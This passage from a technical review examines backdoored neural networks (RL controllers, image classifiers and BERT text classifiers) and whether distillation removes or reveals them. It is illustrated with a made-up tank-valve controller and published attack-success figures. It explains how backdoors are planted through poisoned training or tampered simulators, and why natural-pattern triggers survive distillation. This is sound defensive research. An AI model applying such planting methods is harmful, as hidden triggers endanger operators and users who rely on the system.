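# Distilling a Backdoored Neural Controller: Removing the Backdoor and Detecting It

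## What is a backdoored controller, and what does it mean to distill it?

A neural controller is a neural network that takes in measurements from a machine or an industrial process and outputs the next command, such as a steering angle, a motor torque, or a valve position. A backdoor (or trojan) is behavior that someone has planted in a network during training and that stays hidden until a particular input pattern, the trigger, appears. Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers use it mainly to replace a large network with a small one, but it is also useful for security because a student trained on ordinary inputs often fails to learn its teacher's backdoor. Yoshida and Fujino (2020) proposed this defense for image classifiers in *Countermeasure against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks Utilizing Knowledge Distillation*, reasoning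 that clean data do not activate the backdoor, so the student copies only the teacher's normal behavior.

### Policies, triggers and backdoors

A controller's policy is the function that maps what it observes to what it does. In reinforcement learning, a neural network learns this policy by trial and error. The network acts in a simulator or on the real machine, a reward signal scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Nobody writes rules for individual situations, and the finished policy is a large table of numbers that a person cannot read. *BackdooRL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) therefore assumes that a user who inspects a policy from an outside developer would notice a suspicious branch in the program code but not a backdoor in the network's parameters.

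A backdoored policy gives nearly the same actions as one without the backdoor on clean observations, but gives an action the attacker chose when the trigger is present. In many experiments, the attacker adds something foreign to the input as the trigger. *PNAct* (2025) lists a colored patch in an image, a red sports car in a video and a fixed sequence in a text. A trigger can also consist of ordinary inputs. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) distinguishes attacks that alter the observation from attacks in which the trigger is another agent's sequence of moves. Wang and colleagues built an attack that uses an opponent's moves in simulated two-player contests such as sumo. The opponent sets off the backdoor by standing still for a moment, which cuts the victim's winning rate by 17% to 37%. For a process controller, the equivalent would be a combination of sensor readings that are each unremarkable.

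In this example, where the plant and all its numbers are invented, a neural controller sets a tank's inlet valve once a second. It takes four readings (level, outflow, temperature and supply pressure) and normally keeps the valve about 40% open. When every reading falls in a particular band, 5% of that sensor's range wide, it opens the valve fully. Together the four bands form a small box that fills 0.05^4, or 6.25 millionths, of the space of possible readings. The plant doesn't produce all combinations of readings equally often, so the share of operating time it spends in the box can differ from the box's volume. Here that share is one in a million, or about one second every eleven and a half days. One second of open valve would look like noise on a chart. But an attacker who can feed the controller false readings can keep them in the box until the tank overfills.

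Clean data are inputs without the trigger. If the trigger is a patch, any ordinary photograph is clean. Clean data are harder to obtain for the tank. A year's log holds about 31.5 million states, of which about thirty would lie in the box, and an operator who does not know where the box is cannot remove them. A trigger that looks like ordinary operating data is called an in-distribution trigger.

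Two metrics describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the network handles correctly, and attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wants. The attacker wants both to be high, while a defender tries to lower the attack success rate without reducing clean accuracy.

Both figures come from image classification, where every input has a correct label, and they need some adjusting for controllers. Instead of clean accuracy, researchers report the return (the total reward over a run) or the share of runs that reach the goal. Attack success needs a tolerance, since a continuous command almost never equals the target exactly. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts a triggered state as a success if every component of the command is within 0.2 of the target. *When Backdoors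 Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead counts whole trials with a physical robot. A 90% success rate may therefore refer to triggered states or to whole trials, and the two are not comparable.

### How a controller acquires a backdoor

The attacker needs some influence over training, which is easier to get than it sounds because many users outsource training or download a finished policy. Reinforcement learning trains the network to choose actions that lead to high reward. An attacker who can place the trigger in a few training states, and can influence the consequences of the network's actions there, can therefore make a chosen action the most rewarding one in those states without changing the rest of the task. Normal performance hardly suffers because nearly all of the training is unaltered.

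In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) presented what they believed to be the first backdoor attacks on deep reinforcement learning. Their agents played six Atari games, and the trigger was a patch of three by three pixels in a corner of the screen. The stronger of the two attackers they considered was a company hired to train the agent, which controlled the observations, actions and rewards. The other supplied a tampered training environment and could change only the observations and rewards. Poisoning as few as 20,000 of 80 million states, or 0.025%, was enough to implant the backdoor. With the patch on the screen, agents under a targeted attack took the attacker's chosen action 99% to 100% of the time. In Breakout, a normally trained agent lasted an average of 723 consecutive patched states before losing a life, while one trained by the stronger attacker lasted 24. Without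 the patch, they lasted 613 and 660 states, which made them hard to tell apart because individual games varied so widely.

Atari agents choose from a few joystick moves, whereas a valve position is a number on a continuous scale. Kiourti and colleagues thought controllers with continuous outputs were probably vulnerable too, but left the demonstration to later work. They also noted that every defense known at the time relied on discrete outputs.

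The February 2026 paper by Rathbun and colleagues closes much of that gap, and does so with a weaker attacker. This attacker never touches the victim's computer and only publishes a simulator. Common robotics simulators receive an action and return the next state, while the user computes the reward in separate code, so the attacker can neither change the rewards nor see them. What remains under the attacker's control is the appearance of the returned states and the way in which the simulator carries out some of the agent's actions. That is enough to make it costly for the agent to ignore the target action when the trigger is present. Rathbun and colleagues named the attack Daze and proved that any policy which is optimal in the tampered simulator takes the target action in every triggered state and is also optimal at the honest task. The proof assumes a task in which acting at random is never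 the best strategy, a condition that most control problems meet. It concerns optimal policies, which real training only approaches, so the measured rates matter more:

| Task | Attack success rate | Return with backdoor | Return without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (running) | 92.4% | 1627.8 | 1736.3 |
| Hopper (hopping) | 94.1% | 2321.5 | 2085.4 |
| Reacher (arm) | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection (wheeled robot) | 92.3% | 226.7 | 238.4 |
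| Waiter (robot with a tray task) | 93.2% | 392.7 | 441.3 |

In the first three tasks, the trigger appeared in 1% of training states. The largest loss of normal performance was 11%, in Waiter, where the return of backdoored policies varied by about twice that much. Returns alone would therefore have given a user little evidence of a backdoor.

All of these figures come from simulation. Rathbun and colleagues then moved the last two policies onto physical robots with depth cameras, and recorded one accelerating into a collision at a crossing and the other swerving and dropping the ball it was carrying. Huang and colleagues measured success rates on real hardware. They put a printed patch on the floor in front of a small mobile robot that steers by camera and laser range-finder, and left the laser readings unaltered because a printed patch can't change them. The robot carried out the attacker's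 maneuver in 83.5% of trials with the patch. Without the patch, it reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for a policy without a backdoor. Under the same conditions, the older *TrojDRL* attack succeeded in only 34.5% of trials. Physical backdoors work, but an attack that seems perfect in simulation may be much less effective when the attacker can't alter part of the observation.

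None of these experiments involved a process plant. The proof for Daze requires that triggered states never occur in normal operation, and in the three simulated tasks at the top of the table the researchers ensured this by adding an artificial flag to the observation. The tank's trigger box, by contrast, lies inside normal operation. A policy with that backdoor cannot be strictly optimal at the intended task, because it does the wrong thing for one second every eleven and a half days. The attacker loses very little by this, and Rathbun and colleagues warn that a clever adversary could build the trigger out of realistic features of the environment.

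### What distillation minimizes

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name. The procedure starts from a collection of inputs, the transfer set. The teacher T processes each input x, someone records its output T(x), and the student S trains to give the same output. In general form the loss is

L(S) = E[ d(T(x), S(x)) ], with x drawn from Q.

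Q is the query distribution, the distribution of inputs on which the teacher supplies answers. The function d measures the difference between two outputs, and E is the average. Training adjusts the student's weights to make L small. The formula uses the teacher's outputs in place of correct answers, so a plant operator could distill a controller without labels or knowledge of the reward used to train it.

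The choice of d depends on the output. For classifiers, Hinton and colleagues compared the full lists of class probabilities, after softening them so that the small probabilities of the wrong classes carried some weight. For a valve position, the natural choice is the squared difference between the two commands. However, a small average difference does not guarantee the same behavior. In *Policy Distillation* (2015), Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues transferred game-playing policies from networks that assign a value to each possible action. In Breakout, students that matched those values by squared error reached 34% of the teacher's score, while students that matched a sharpened probability distribution over the actions reached 95%. The squared error was low, but the best action's value is often only slightly higher than the next best, and squared error gives such small differences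 almost no weight.

For backdoors, the choice of Q matters at least as much as the choice of d. A controller's inputs come from trajectories, and *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) notes that some methods collect them by running the teacher, some by running the student, and some by mixing the two. Rusu and colleagues used only the teacher's trajectories, which is still the usual practice according to *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). For the tank, inputs replayed from plant logs would land in the box about once per million queries, while readings drawn uniformly from the whole sensor range would land there about six times per million.

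The support of Q is the set of inputs it can produce. If the trigger lies outside the support, a student with the backdoor and a student without it can have exactly the same loss, and nothing in the training favors the backdoored one. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) go further in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, saying that the student learns only from the support of the distillation data. This correctly describes the training signal, but the teacher can still affect the student's behavior outside the support. When Hinton and colleagues removed every handwritten 3 from the transfer set, the student still recognized 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and all but 14 after they corrected a single output bias. A network's behavior on inputs it never received depends on how it generalizes, which a teacher's soft outputs also influence.

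Fidelity is how closely the student matches the teacher on a stated set of inputs, and disagreement is the difference between their outputs on a single input. Fidelity means little unless the set is stated, because a student of the tank controller could match it on 999,999 operating states in a million and still not reproduce the backdoor at all.

### Three procedures under one name

In the literature, "distillation" refers to at least three things a defender might do with a suspect network (one that may contain a backdoor).

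In clean-data distillation, the suspect network is the teacher. The student starts from random weights, so it has no backdoor at first and could acquire one only through the teacher's outputs. After training, the defender discards the suspect network and deploys the student. Yoshida and Fujino used this procedure with unlabeled clean images as the transfer set.

In guided repair, the suspect network is the student rather than the teacher. Its teacher is a copy of itself that the defender has fine-tuned (trained a little further) on a small set of clean data. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) aligns the inner layers of the two networks. Unlike a fresh student, this one has the backdoor in its weights from the start, so training has to remove it. Success with a fresh student is therefore poor evidence that a repair will succeed, and vice versa, even though papers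 on both report "distillation" and a lower attack success rate.

Surrogate extraction also uses the suspect network as the teacher, but the student is a simpler model that people or verification tools can examine. The student is often a decision tree, which checks a series of thresholds, such as whether the level is above 60%, and has a command at the end of each branch. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) train such trees on the states that a policy visits, labeled with the network's actions, and present the method as derived from distillation. The tree may replace the network or serve as its documentation while the network stays in service.

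Clean-data distillation and surrogate extraction are nearly the same operation. Both record the suspect network's commands on a set of states and fit a new model to them. A defender uses distillation to get a fresh student without the backdoor, while an inspector uses extraction to get a readable surrogate that should show it.

For the tank, a tree with a branch that opens the valve fully for states in the box would reveal the backdoor. If the tree instead kept the valve near 40% throughout, it would seem to show that the controller had no backdoor. On the plant's own operating data, the two trees would differ in one state in a million.

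## How well does distillation on clean data remove a backdoor?

On image classifiers with conventional triggers, distilling a suspect network into a fresh student removes the backdoor almost completely. Using distillation to repair the suspect network's own weights is less reliable, and the result depends on how much clean data the defender has, the method's settings, and how the attacker trained the network. There seem to be no measurements of either procedure on clean data for reinforcement-learning policies.

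### Distilling into a fresh student

Yoshida and Fujino distilled a backdoored classifier on unlabeled clean images and reported that the student performed as well as a network that had never had a backdoor. In 2026, Lee and colleagues published detailed figures for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They were developing a backdoor that survives distillation and tested four conventional ones for comparison. BadNets puts a small patch on the image, Blend overlays a faint pattern on the whole image, Refool adds what looks like a reflection in glass, and WaNet warps the image slightly.

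Lee and colleagues distilled each backdoored network into a smaller one on clean ImageNet photographs. They did this with two pairs of networks from the ResNet family, a common design for image classifiers: a ResNet50 teaching a ResNet18, and a ResNet18 teaching a version of itself with half as many channels. The attack success rates were:

| Trigger | ResNet50 teacher | ResNet18 student | ResNet18 teacher | Half-width student |
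|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.11% | 0.11% | 99.00% | 0.12% |
| Blend | 99.89% | 0.10% | 99.64% | 0.12% |
| Refool | 97.73% | 0.80% | 96.37% | 0.98% |
| WaNet | 99.98% | 0.09% | 98.25% | 0.58% |

With 1,000 classes, random guessing would hit the attacker's class 0.1% of the time, so BadNets and Blend had no measurable effect on either student. Refool still succeeded at eight to ten times chance, and WaNet at about six times chance in the smaller student. These results may be traces of the backdoor or ordinary mistakes, since a reflection or a warp makes a picture harder to recognize and the errors may favor some classes. Testing a network without a backdoor on the same altered pictures would show which, but Lee and colleagues give no figure for that. Either way, an attack that works less than 1% of the time is of little use to an attacker.

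The ResNet18 students of backdoored teachers were also about as accurate as the student of a clean teacher. They classified 70.4% to 71.0% of clean photographs correctly, compared with 70.5% for the clean teacher's student.

However, the students trained on far more data than most defenders have. They used clean ImageNet with its correct labels, and the loss weighted the teacher's outputs at 0.7 and the labels at 0.3. A defender with that much labeled data has little need for the suspect network, since a ResNet18 trained on the labels alone reached 69.76% accuracy, only 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points below the distilled students. The results are good evidence that these backdoors don't pass to a fresh student, but they don't show how accurate the student would be if the defender had only a few thousand images.

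*MEDIC* (Xu, Tao and colleagues) tested distillation with only a few percent of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. A student trained from scratch on the suspect network's outputs was clearly less accurate than the suspect network, and so was a network trained from scratch on the labels. This loss of accuracy is a good reason to keep the suspect network's weights and repair them, as most later methods do.

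### Neural attention distillation

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the suspect network on clean data, but this often fails to remove the backdoor. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored ResNet50 networks on 1% of ImageNet, the Blend attack still succeeded 99.9% of the time and Refool 92.3%. BadNets' success rate fell to 0.7%, but clean accuracy fell with it, from 76.5% to 52.5%.

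Neural attention distillation (NAD), the guided repair of Li and colleagues, builds on fine-tuning and has three steps:

1. Copy the suspect network and fine-tune the copy on a small clean set D. The copy is now the teacher, and its weights stay fixed.
2. Pass each clean image through both the teacher and the original suspect network, which is the student. At several depths, compute an attention map for each network.
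3. Adjust the student's weights so that its maps match the teacher's while it still gives the correct labels.

A layer of an image network outputs a stack of grids called channels, and each cell of a grid records how strongly that channel responds to one part of the picture. The attention map collapses the stack into a single grid. Li and colleagues tried several ways of doing this and got the best results by adding up the squares:

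A(F) = Σ_c |F_c|²

Here F_c is the grid for channel c, and the sum runs over all channels. The map is high wherever the layer as a whole responds strongly. It is unrelated to the attention layers of language models. On a picture with the BadNets patch, the backdoored network's maps were concentrated on the corner with the patch. After the repair, that corner was almost blank in the deepest map.

At layer l, the loss measures the distance between the teacher's map and the student's, after dividing each by its own length:

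L_att(l) = ‖ A(F_T) / ‖A(F_T)‖ − A(F_S) / ‖A(F_S)‖ ‖

The division removes the overall strength of the response, so only its pattern over the picture counts. The student's total loss adds up these distances and combines them with the usual classification error CE:

L_total = E[ CE(S(x), y) + β · Σ_l L_att(l) ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

The weight β controls how much the student cares about matching the maps compared with getting the labels right.

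BadNets still succeeded 98.44% of the time when Li and colleagues matched the raw activations channel by channel, compared with 3.81% when they matched attention maps, which sum the squared activations over all channels. They explain that the neurons responsible for the backdoor barely respond to clean images, so matching each channel separately corrects them very little, while matching the summed map corrects them along with the rest. This can only work for neurons that respond at least weakly, because a channel at exactly zero gets no gradient from a sum of squares.

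Li and colleagues tested NAD against six attacks, five on CIFAR-10 and Refool on a set of traffic signs, with 5% of the clean training data:

| Attack | Success before | After fine-tuning | After NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 17.18% | 4.77% |
| Trojan | 100% | 71.76% | 19.63% |
| Blend | 99.97% | 36.60% | 4.04% |
| Clean-label | 99.21% | 75.08% | 9.18% |
| SIG | 99.91% | 9.18% | 2.52% |
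| Refool | 95.16% | 14.38% | 3.18% |
| Average | 99.04% | 37.36% | 7.22% |

The Trojan attack uses a small square whose pattern the attacker computes from the network. The clean-label attack poisons images without changing their labels, and SIG overlays a wave pattern. NAD reduced average clean accuracy from 83.50% to 80.83%, about the same loss as with fine-tuning.

Distillation did not fully remove every backdoor, even though the average attack success rate of 7.22% is below the 10% that random guessing among ten classes would give. That baseline is too high, because the repaired networks classified about four in five clean pictures correctly. If their mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, they would assign only about 2% of pictures to the attacker's class. By that standard, distillation nearly removed SIG, but the clean-label attack still succeeded at about four times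 the 2% rate and Trojan at about nine times.

NAD removed backdoors much more effectively with more clean data. With 1% of the training set, the attack success rate still averaged 35.93% and accuracy fell by 4.69 points. With 20%, NAD almost completely removed each of the six backdoors.

NAD works surprisingly well given that its teacher is only partly clean. Fine-tuning alone left more than a third of attacks working, yet the student retains less of the backdoor than a teacher cleaned this way. Li and colleagues found that the student loses this advantage if training goes on too long, because it comes to resemble the teacher. They recommend stopping once accuracy on clean validation images levels off, after about five passes through the data. Repeating the procedure didn't help, and sometimes raised the attack success rate by about two points.

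The teacher doesn't have to come from the suspect network. Li and colleagues also trained teachers from scratch on the 5% of clean data. These teachers were only 61% to 65% accurate, but distilling from them still reduced the success rate of the BadNets attack to between 3% and 5%. The resulting students were 75% to 79% accurate, a few points lower than with a fine-tuned teacher.

Li and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method by moving the patch to the center of the image, where the object usually is and where a network without a backdoor responds strongly too. With the patch at full contrast, the attack still succeeded 90.77% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 5.83% after NAD.

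Xu and colleagues got much worse results when they tested NAD on CIFAR-10 with the same share of clean data. It worked on BadNets, leaving 3.0%, but left the clean-label attack at 95.9% and SIG at 55.8%. They attribute the difference from earlier papers to their use of data augmentation (random changes to the training images) when training the backdoored networks. For the clean-label attack, they showed that augmentation alone made the backdoor much harder to remove. Augmentation is routine in training, so an attacker might use it without thinking about defenses. The figures in the table above are therefore closer to a best case than to what a defender should expect with a network from an unknown supplier.

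### Setting β without knowing the trigger

Li and colleagues used a different β for each attack. A larger β removed more of the backdoor, but at β = 50,000 the classifier lost more than half of its accuracy. Finding the best compromise for a given attack requires measuring the attack success rate, which requires the trigger. A defender who had the trigger could instead train the network on triggered images with the correct labels.

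Li and colleagues suggest that a defender with only clean data raise β until clean accuracy falls to the lowest acceptable level. This relies on their finding that a larger β always removed more of the backdoor.

A defender can't determine from the rule or from clean accuracy how much of the backdoor is left. In the experiments with 5% of the data, the fine-tuned network with the clean-label backdoor was 81.73% accurate on clean images, and the trigger worked 75.08% of the time. The network that NAD had repaired after a BadNets attack was 81.17% accurate, and the trigger worked 4.77% of the time. A defender comparing the two on clean accuracy would have slightly preferred the fine-tuned network.

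A defender could also plant their own triggers in copies of the suspect network, find the β that removes them, and apply that value to the original. This would let the defender measure the attack success rate for the planted triggers, though not for the original backdoor. One planted trigger would be a poor guide, because fine-tuning left attack success rates between 9% and 75% across the six attacks above. It would be more cautious to plant several different triggers, with augmentation during planting, and use the largest β that any of them needs. Even that β might not remove a trigger unlike all of them.

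### Later variants

MEDIC, the method that Xu and colleagues proposed, returns to a student with random weights but tries to get by with little data. The student has the same architecture as the suspect network, so each neuron in one corresponds to a neuron in the other. Training makes the student match the activations of these neurons as well as the correct labels, which gives it far more information per image than the outputs alone. The cloning part of the loss is

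L_clone = E[ Σ_i w_i(x) · ((f*_i(x) − f_i(x)) / σ_i)² ]

where f*_i is the activation of neuron i in the suspect network, f_i is the same neuron's activation in the student, and σ_i is the typical spread of the activation. The weight w_i(x) is large only if the neuron is unusually active on image x and also has a strong influence on the answer. Neurons that do little on clean images thus have little effect on the student.

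Across nine attacks, MEDIC reduced the average attack success rate to 8.5% and lowered accuracy by about two points. The success rate fell to 16.8% for the clean-label attack that had defeated NAD and to 1.5% for SIG. Without the importance weights, the average was 36%. The student trained without them still acquired a good part of the backdoor, despite random initialization and only clean training images, because it had to reproduce the suspect network's internal activations. Starting from a random initialization is therefore not enough by itself, and what the student has to imitate also matters.

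Lee and colleagues also cite neural behavior alignment (NBA), a distillation defense that Ying and Wu published in 2023, as an example of how distillation removes the association between trigger and target.

The clearest evidence on the student's starting weights comes from text classification. In *BeDKD*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025) planted six kinds of backdoor in short-text classifiers built on BERT, a pre-trained language encoder. As a baseline, they distilled the suspect network on clean texts into a student that began as an exact copy of it. On film reviews, the average attack success rate after distillation was still 92.91%. This is expected, because a copy already gives the same outputs as its teacher, so the imitation part of the loss starts at zero, with nothing to correct.

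BeDKD solves this problem by using poisoned examples. The defender first trains another copy of the suspect network on a few clean texts with deliberately wrong labels, which disrupts its normal behavior but leaves the backdoor largely intact. The defender then runs the untrusted training set through both the copy and the original. If their outputs still agree on a text, it probably contains the trigger. Finally, the defender trains the student by alternating between matching the suspect network on clean texts and moving away from it on the flagged ones. On the film reviews, this reduced the average attack success rate to 1.79%, and it worked about as well on offensive tweets and news articles. The defender needs only a few dozen flagged texts, so the search doesn't have to find every poisoned one. But the method requires the poisoned training set, which a company that has bought a finished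 network will rarely have.

Wu and colleagues compared BeDKD with W2SDefense, a 2024 method in which a separate BERT encoder, fine-tuned on clean texts, teaches the suspect network. W2SDefense left an average attack success rate of 27.25% on film reviews, 17.61% on tweets and 3.34% on news. Its teacher has no backdoor to pass on, but Wu and colleagues object that training it takes a large amount of clean text.

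In image clustering, distilling from a clean teacher only partly undid a backdoor. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) attacks networks that sort unlabeled images into groups. The attack has no target label, and the trigger causes images to be put in the wrong group. A clean network grouped 89.0% of triggered images correctly, and the backdoored one 73.3%. Distilling from a clean teacher raised the backdoored network to 85.8%, recovering about four fifths of the lost accuracy. Zhou and colleagues call this mitigation rather than a complete solution. A defender who had a good clean teacher could also use it in place of the distilled network.

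The methods differ mainly in where the student starts and in what the defender must have:

| Work | Student starts from | Student imitates | Data for the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshida and Fujino | Random weights | Suspect network's outputs | Unlabeled clean images |
| Lee and colleagues | Random weights | Suspect network's outputs | Clean ImageNet with labels |
| Xu and colleagues (MEDIC) | Random weights | Suspect network's important neurons | 5% of CIFAR-10, labeled |
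| Li and colleagues (NAD) | Suspect network's weights | Fine-tuned copy of the suspect network | 5% of the training set, labeled |
| Wu and colleagues (BeDKD) | Suspect network's weights | Suspect network, on clean texts only | 320 labeled clean texts per class and 32 poisoned ones |
| Zhou and colleagues | Suspect network's weights | Separately trained clean network | About 10% of the images, clean and unlabeled |

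The main drawback of starting the student from random weights is that it needs more data to be accurate than a student that starts from the suspect network's weights. The latter starts with the backdoor, though, and needs a different teacher or examples of the trigger to remove it. The attack success rates of these methods can't be ranked because they come from different attacks and from tasks with between two and a thousand classes.

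### Evidence on policies

Nearly all of this evidence is about classifiers, mostly image classifiers. There seems to be no published experiment that measures how much of the backdoor remains after distilling a backdoored reinforcement-learning policy on clean data, though one may exist under another name.

The closest work is *TMT* (2026), which concerns robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its repair uses a frozen copy of the backdoored policy as the teacher T, and a student S that starts from the same weights. The teacher acts on what it observes in a clean environment, and the same actions also drive a second environment that contains the trigger. This yields pairs of observations, o without the trigger and o′ with it, from the same point in the task. Leaving out the instruction, which is the same for both, the loss is

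L(S) = E[ ‖S(o) − T(o)‖² + ‖S(o′) − T(o)‖² ]

The student thus learns to act when the trigger is present as the teacher does when it is absent. As with the copied BERT network, the student initially matches the teacher exactly on clean observations, so only the triggered observations change it at first. Someone who doesn't know the trigger can't produce triggered observations, and without them the method would leave the policy unchanged.

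Other defenses for policies don't use distillation. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) covers agents that compete against an opponent, whose moves can serve as the trigger. It searches for moves that make the suspect agent fail, then trains the agent to stop responding to them. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) examines an earlier defense that leaves the policy unchanged and filters its observations, keeping only the directions in which clean observations vary. The filter neutralized a simple trigger but failed against one that lay within those directions, because the trigger still reached the agent.

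Some conditions are better for a plant controller than in the image experiments. The tank's operator has 31.5 million logged states from a single year, and the suspect controller can supply a command for every one of them. That is enough data to train a fresh student on the outputs alone, without reusing the suspect weights, which is the procedure that worked best on classifiers. But the student would lack the labels that helped Lee and colleagues' students, so it would have only the suspect controller's commands to learn from. It would also have to hold the level steady for months, which tests on separate photographs don't measure. The biggest difference is that the ImageNet photographs did not contain the attacker's patch, whereas about thirty of the tank's logged states lie inside the trigger box, each paired with the attacker's command.

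## Why does the backdoor vanish from the student, and when does it survive?

A fresh student usually doesn't learn the backdoor because it is trained to match the teacher on inputs from the query distribution, where the trigger appears too rarely, if at all, to have much effect on the loss. This protection fails if the queries include the trigger or something close to it, or if the teacher's answers to ordinary inputs carry traces of the backdoor. It also doesn't help against a trigger that misleads even networks that have no backdoor.

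### The support argument

Call the set of inputs that activate the backdoor the trigger region R, and let e be the probability that a query falls in it. The distillation loss then has two parts:

L(S) = (1 − e) · E[ d(T(x), S(x)) | x outside R ] + e · E[ d(T(x), S(x)) | x in R ]

If M is the largest value that d can take, the second part is at most e · M. So if two students agree everywhere outside R, but only one has the backdoor, their losses differ by at most e · M. When e is zero, the trigger lies outside the support of Q and the two losses are identical. Lee and colleagues call this support mismatch, and think that it, rather than a weakness of any particular trigger, is why conventional triggers don't reach the student.

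For the tank, e is one in a million. If the valve position is a number from 0 to 1 and d is the squared difference, M is 1. Inside the box, the teacher commands 1.0 and a student without the backdoor commands about 0.4, so the squared difference is about 0.36. Leaving out the backdoor therefore adds about 0.00000036 to the average loss. A student that is off by one percentage point in every state has a loss of 0.0001, nearly 280 times as much. Training would probably stop while ordinary errors still added more to the loss than the missing backdoor did.

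If the operator makes n independent queries, they all miss the trigger region with probability (1 − e)^n, which is close to exp(−n·e) when e is small. For 100,000 states of normal operation, the expected number of hits is 0.1, and the chance of no hits is about 90%. If there are no hits and the backdoor changes nothing outside the trigger region, the recorded commands are exactly those that a controller without the backdoor would have given, so no training procedure could recover the backdoor from the record.

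The chance of no hit falls quickly as the log grows:

| States | Operating time | Expected hits | Chance of no hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 28 hours | 0.1 | 90% |
| 693,000 | 8 days | 0.7 | 50% |
| 3 million | 35 days | 3 | 5% |
| 31.5 million | 1 year | 31.5 | 2 in 100 trillion |

In the image experiments, repairs worked better with more clean data. For the tank, a longer log makes the student more accurate, but nobody can certify that the log is clean, so a longer log is also more likely to expose the student to the backdoor.

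Consecutive plant states are not independent, so the chance of missing the trigger depends on how the states are sampled. If the readings stay in the box for ten seconds at a time, they enter it only about once every 116 days, and a continuous log of 100,000 seconds has a 99% chance of missing it. Drawing the same number of states at random from the whole year brings that chance back to about 90%. The continuous log is less likely to contain the trigger, but it covers only 28 hours of the plant's normal operation.

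### What the student does in the trigger region

If no query lands in the trigger region, the student's behavior there depends on how it extrapolates from other states. The planted behavior is gone, but the new behavior is not guaranteed to be safe.

The tank's box lies in the middle of normal operation, surrounded by states with commands near 40%, so a reasonably smooth student will probably command about 40% inside it too. A trigger far from normal readings has no such states around it. Suppose the outflow in the log stays between 30% and 50% of its range, the valve command equals the outflow, and the student extrapolates this relationship linearly. An attacker who feeds the student a false outflow reading of 100% then gets a fully open valve, and the tank overfills as it would have with the backdoor, even though the student doesn't have one.

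The attack success rate doesn't measure this risk. A rate near zero means only that the student rarely produces the attacker's chosen output. An image classifier that assigned every patched photograph to a wrong class other than the attacker's target would have the same attack success rate as one that classified them all correctly.

In the same way, distillation removes rare behavior that the operator wants to keep. Suppose the teacher learned in simulation to close the valve when the supply pressure surges, and the log contains no surge. The loss then penalizes the student no more for failing to copy that response than for failing to copy the backdoor, because e · M doesn't depend on whether the behavior in R is harmful.

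### Why repair needs a different explanation

In neural attention distillation (NAD), which starts from the suspect network's own weights, the support argument works against the defender. For squared error, one training step changes a weight w_j in proportion to

E[ (T(x) − S(x)) · ∂S(x)/∂w_j ], with x drawn from Q.

The derivative measures how much the student's output responds to a small change in the weight. If a weight matters only inside the trigger region, its derivative is zero on every clean input, so training leaves it at its starting value unless it includes weight decay, a common addition that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The starting value is random in a fresh student and set by the attacker in the suspect network.

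NAD can therefore work only to the extent that the backdoor shares weights with normal behavior, so that corrections on clean images also change the response to the trigger. To measure this overlap, Lee and colleagues picked the four channels that contributed most to the attacker's class on triggered images, then ranked them by their contribution on 20,000 clean photographs. For conventional backdoors, these channels ranked between the 0.6th percentile (WaNet) and the 21st (Blend), so these backdoors rely on parts of the network that clean images use very little.

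However, the ranking doesn't predict which backdoors a defender can remove. Fine-tuning on 1% of ImageNet left Blend intact but reduced WaNet's success rate to zero. If overlap were the whole explanation, it should have removed Blend and left WaNet intact. For a fresh student, the support argument gives a formula with a measurable quantity. Repair has no equivalent formula, and the evidence that it works is only experimental.

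### Triggers that occur in clean data

The support argument fails most plainly when the trigger is part of the clean data. Lee and colleagues tested backdoors triggered by patterns that already occur in ordinary photographs. One was a local pattern present in about 5% of the training pictures, and the other was spread across the whole picture and present in about 3%. They used the same clean ImageNet distillation that had removed the conventional backdoors, and got these attack success rates:

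| Natural trigger | ResNet50 teacher | ResNet18 student | ResNet18 teacher | Half-width student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local pattern | 99.95% | 96.23% | 99.93% | 94.83% |
| Image-wide pattern | 100% | 96.65% | 100% | 98.96% |

Lee and colleagues summarize this as more than 96% in both pairs, but that is true of only three of the four students. The backdoors also passed to students with quite different designs, succeeding 85% to 96% of the time. The channels behind these backdoors were more active on clean photographs than the channels behind conventional backdoors, at the 28th percentile for the image-wide pattern and the 79th for the local one.

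Lee and colleagues then kept the teacher fixed and changed only the queries. On a subset of 50 ImageNet classes that included the attacker's target class, the student's attack success rate was 94.68% for the local pattern and 99.96% for the image-wide one. On a subset without the target class, both rates were zero. They conclude that the support was lost because the queries left out the target class.

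This result is weaker evidence than it seems. The student presumably still saw the patterns in pictures of the other classes. A student that never receives an example of the target class may be unable to choose it, whatever the picture contains. A valve controller has no such limit, because its output can take any position, and full opening may well occur in normal operation.

In the half-width student, reducing the weight on the teacher's outputs from 0.7 to 0.5, with the rest on the correct labels, lowered the local pattern's success from 94.83% to 52.51%. The image-wide pattern still succeeded 94.82% of the time. The tank's operator has no correct labels, so they could not weaken the backdoor this way.

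### Synthetic and out-of-distribution queries

Sometimes the defender has no operating data and has to make up the queries. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, tested how this affects a backdoor. They planted ten triggers in classifiers for CIFAR-10 and distilled each classifier by four methods. One method used 10,000 clean training images, two generated images by searching for inputs on which the teacher and the student disagreed, and one used patches cut from a single large photograph.

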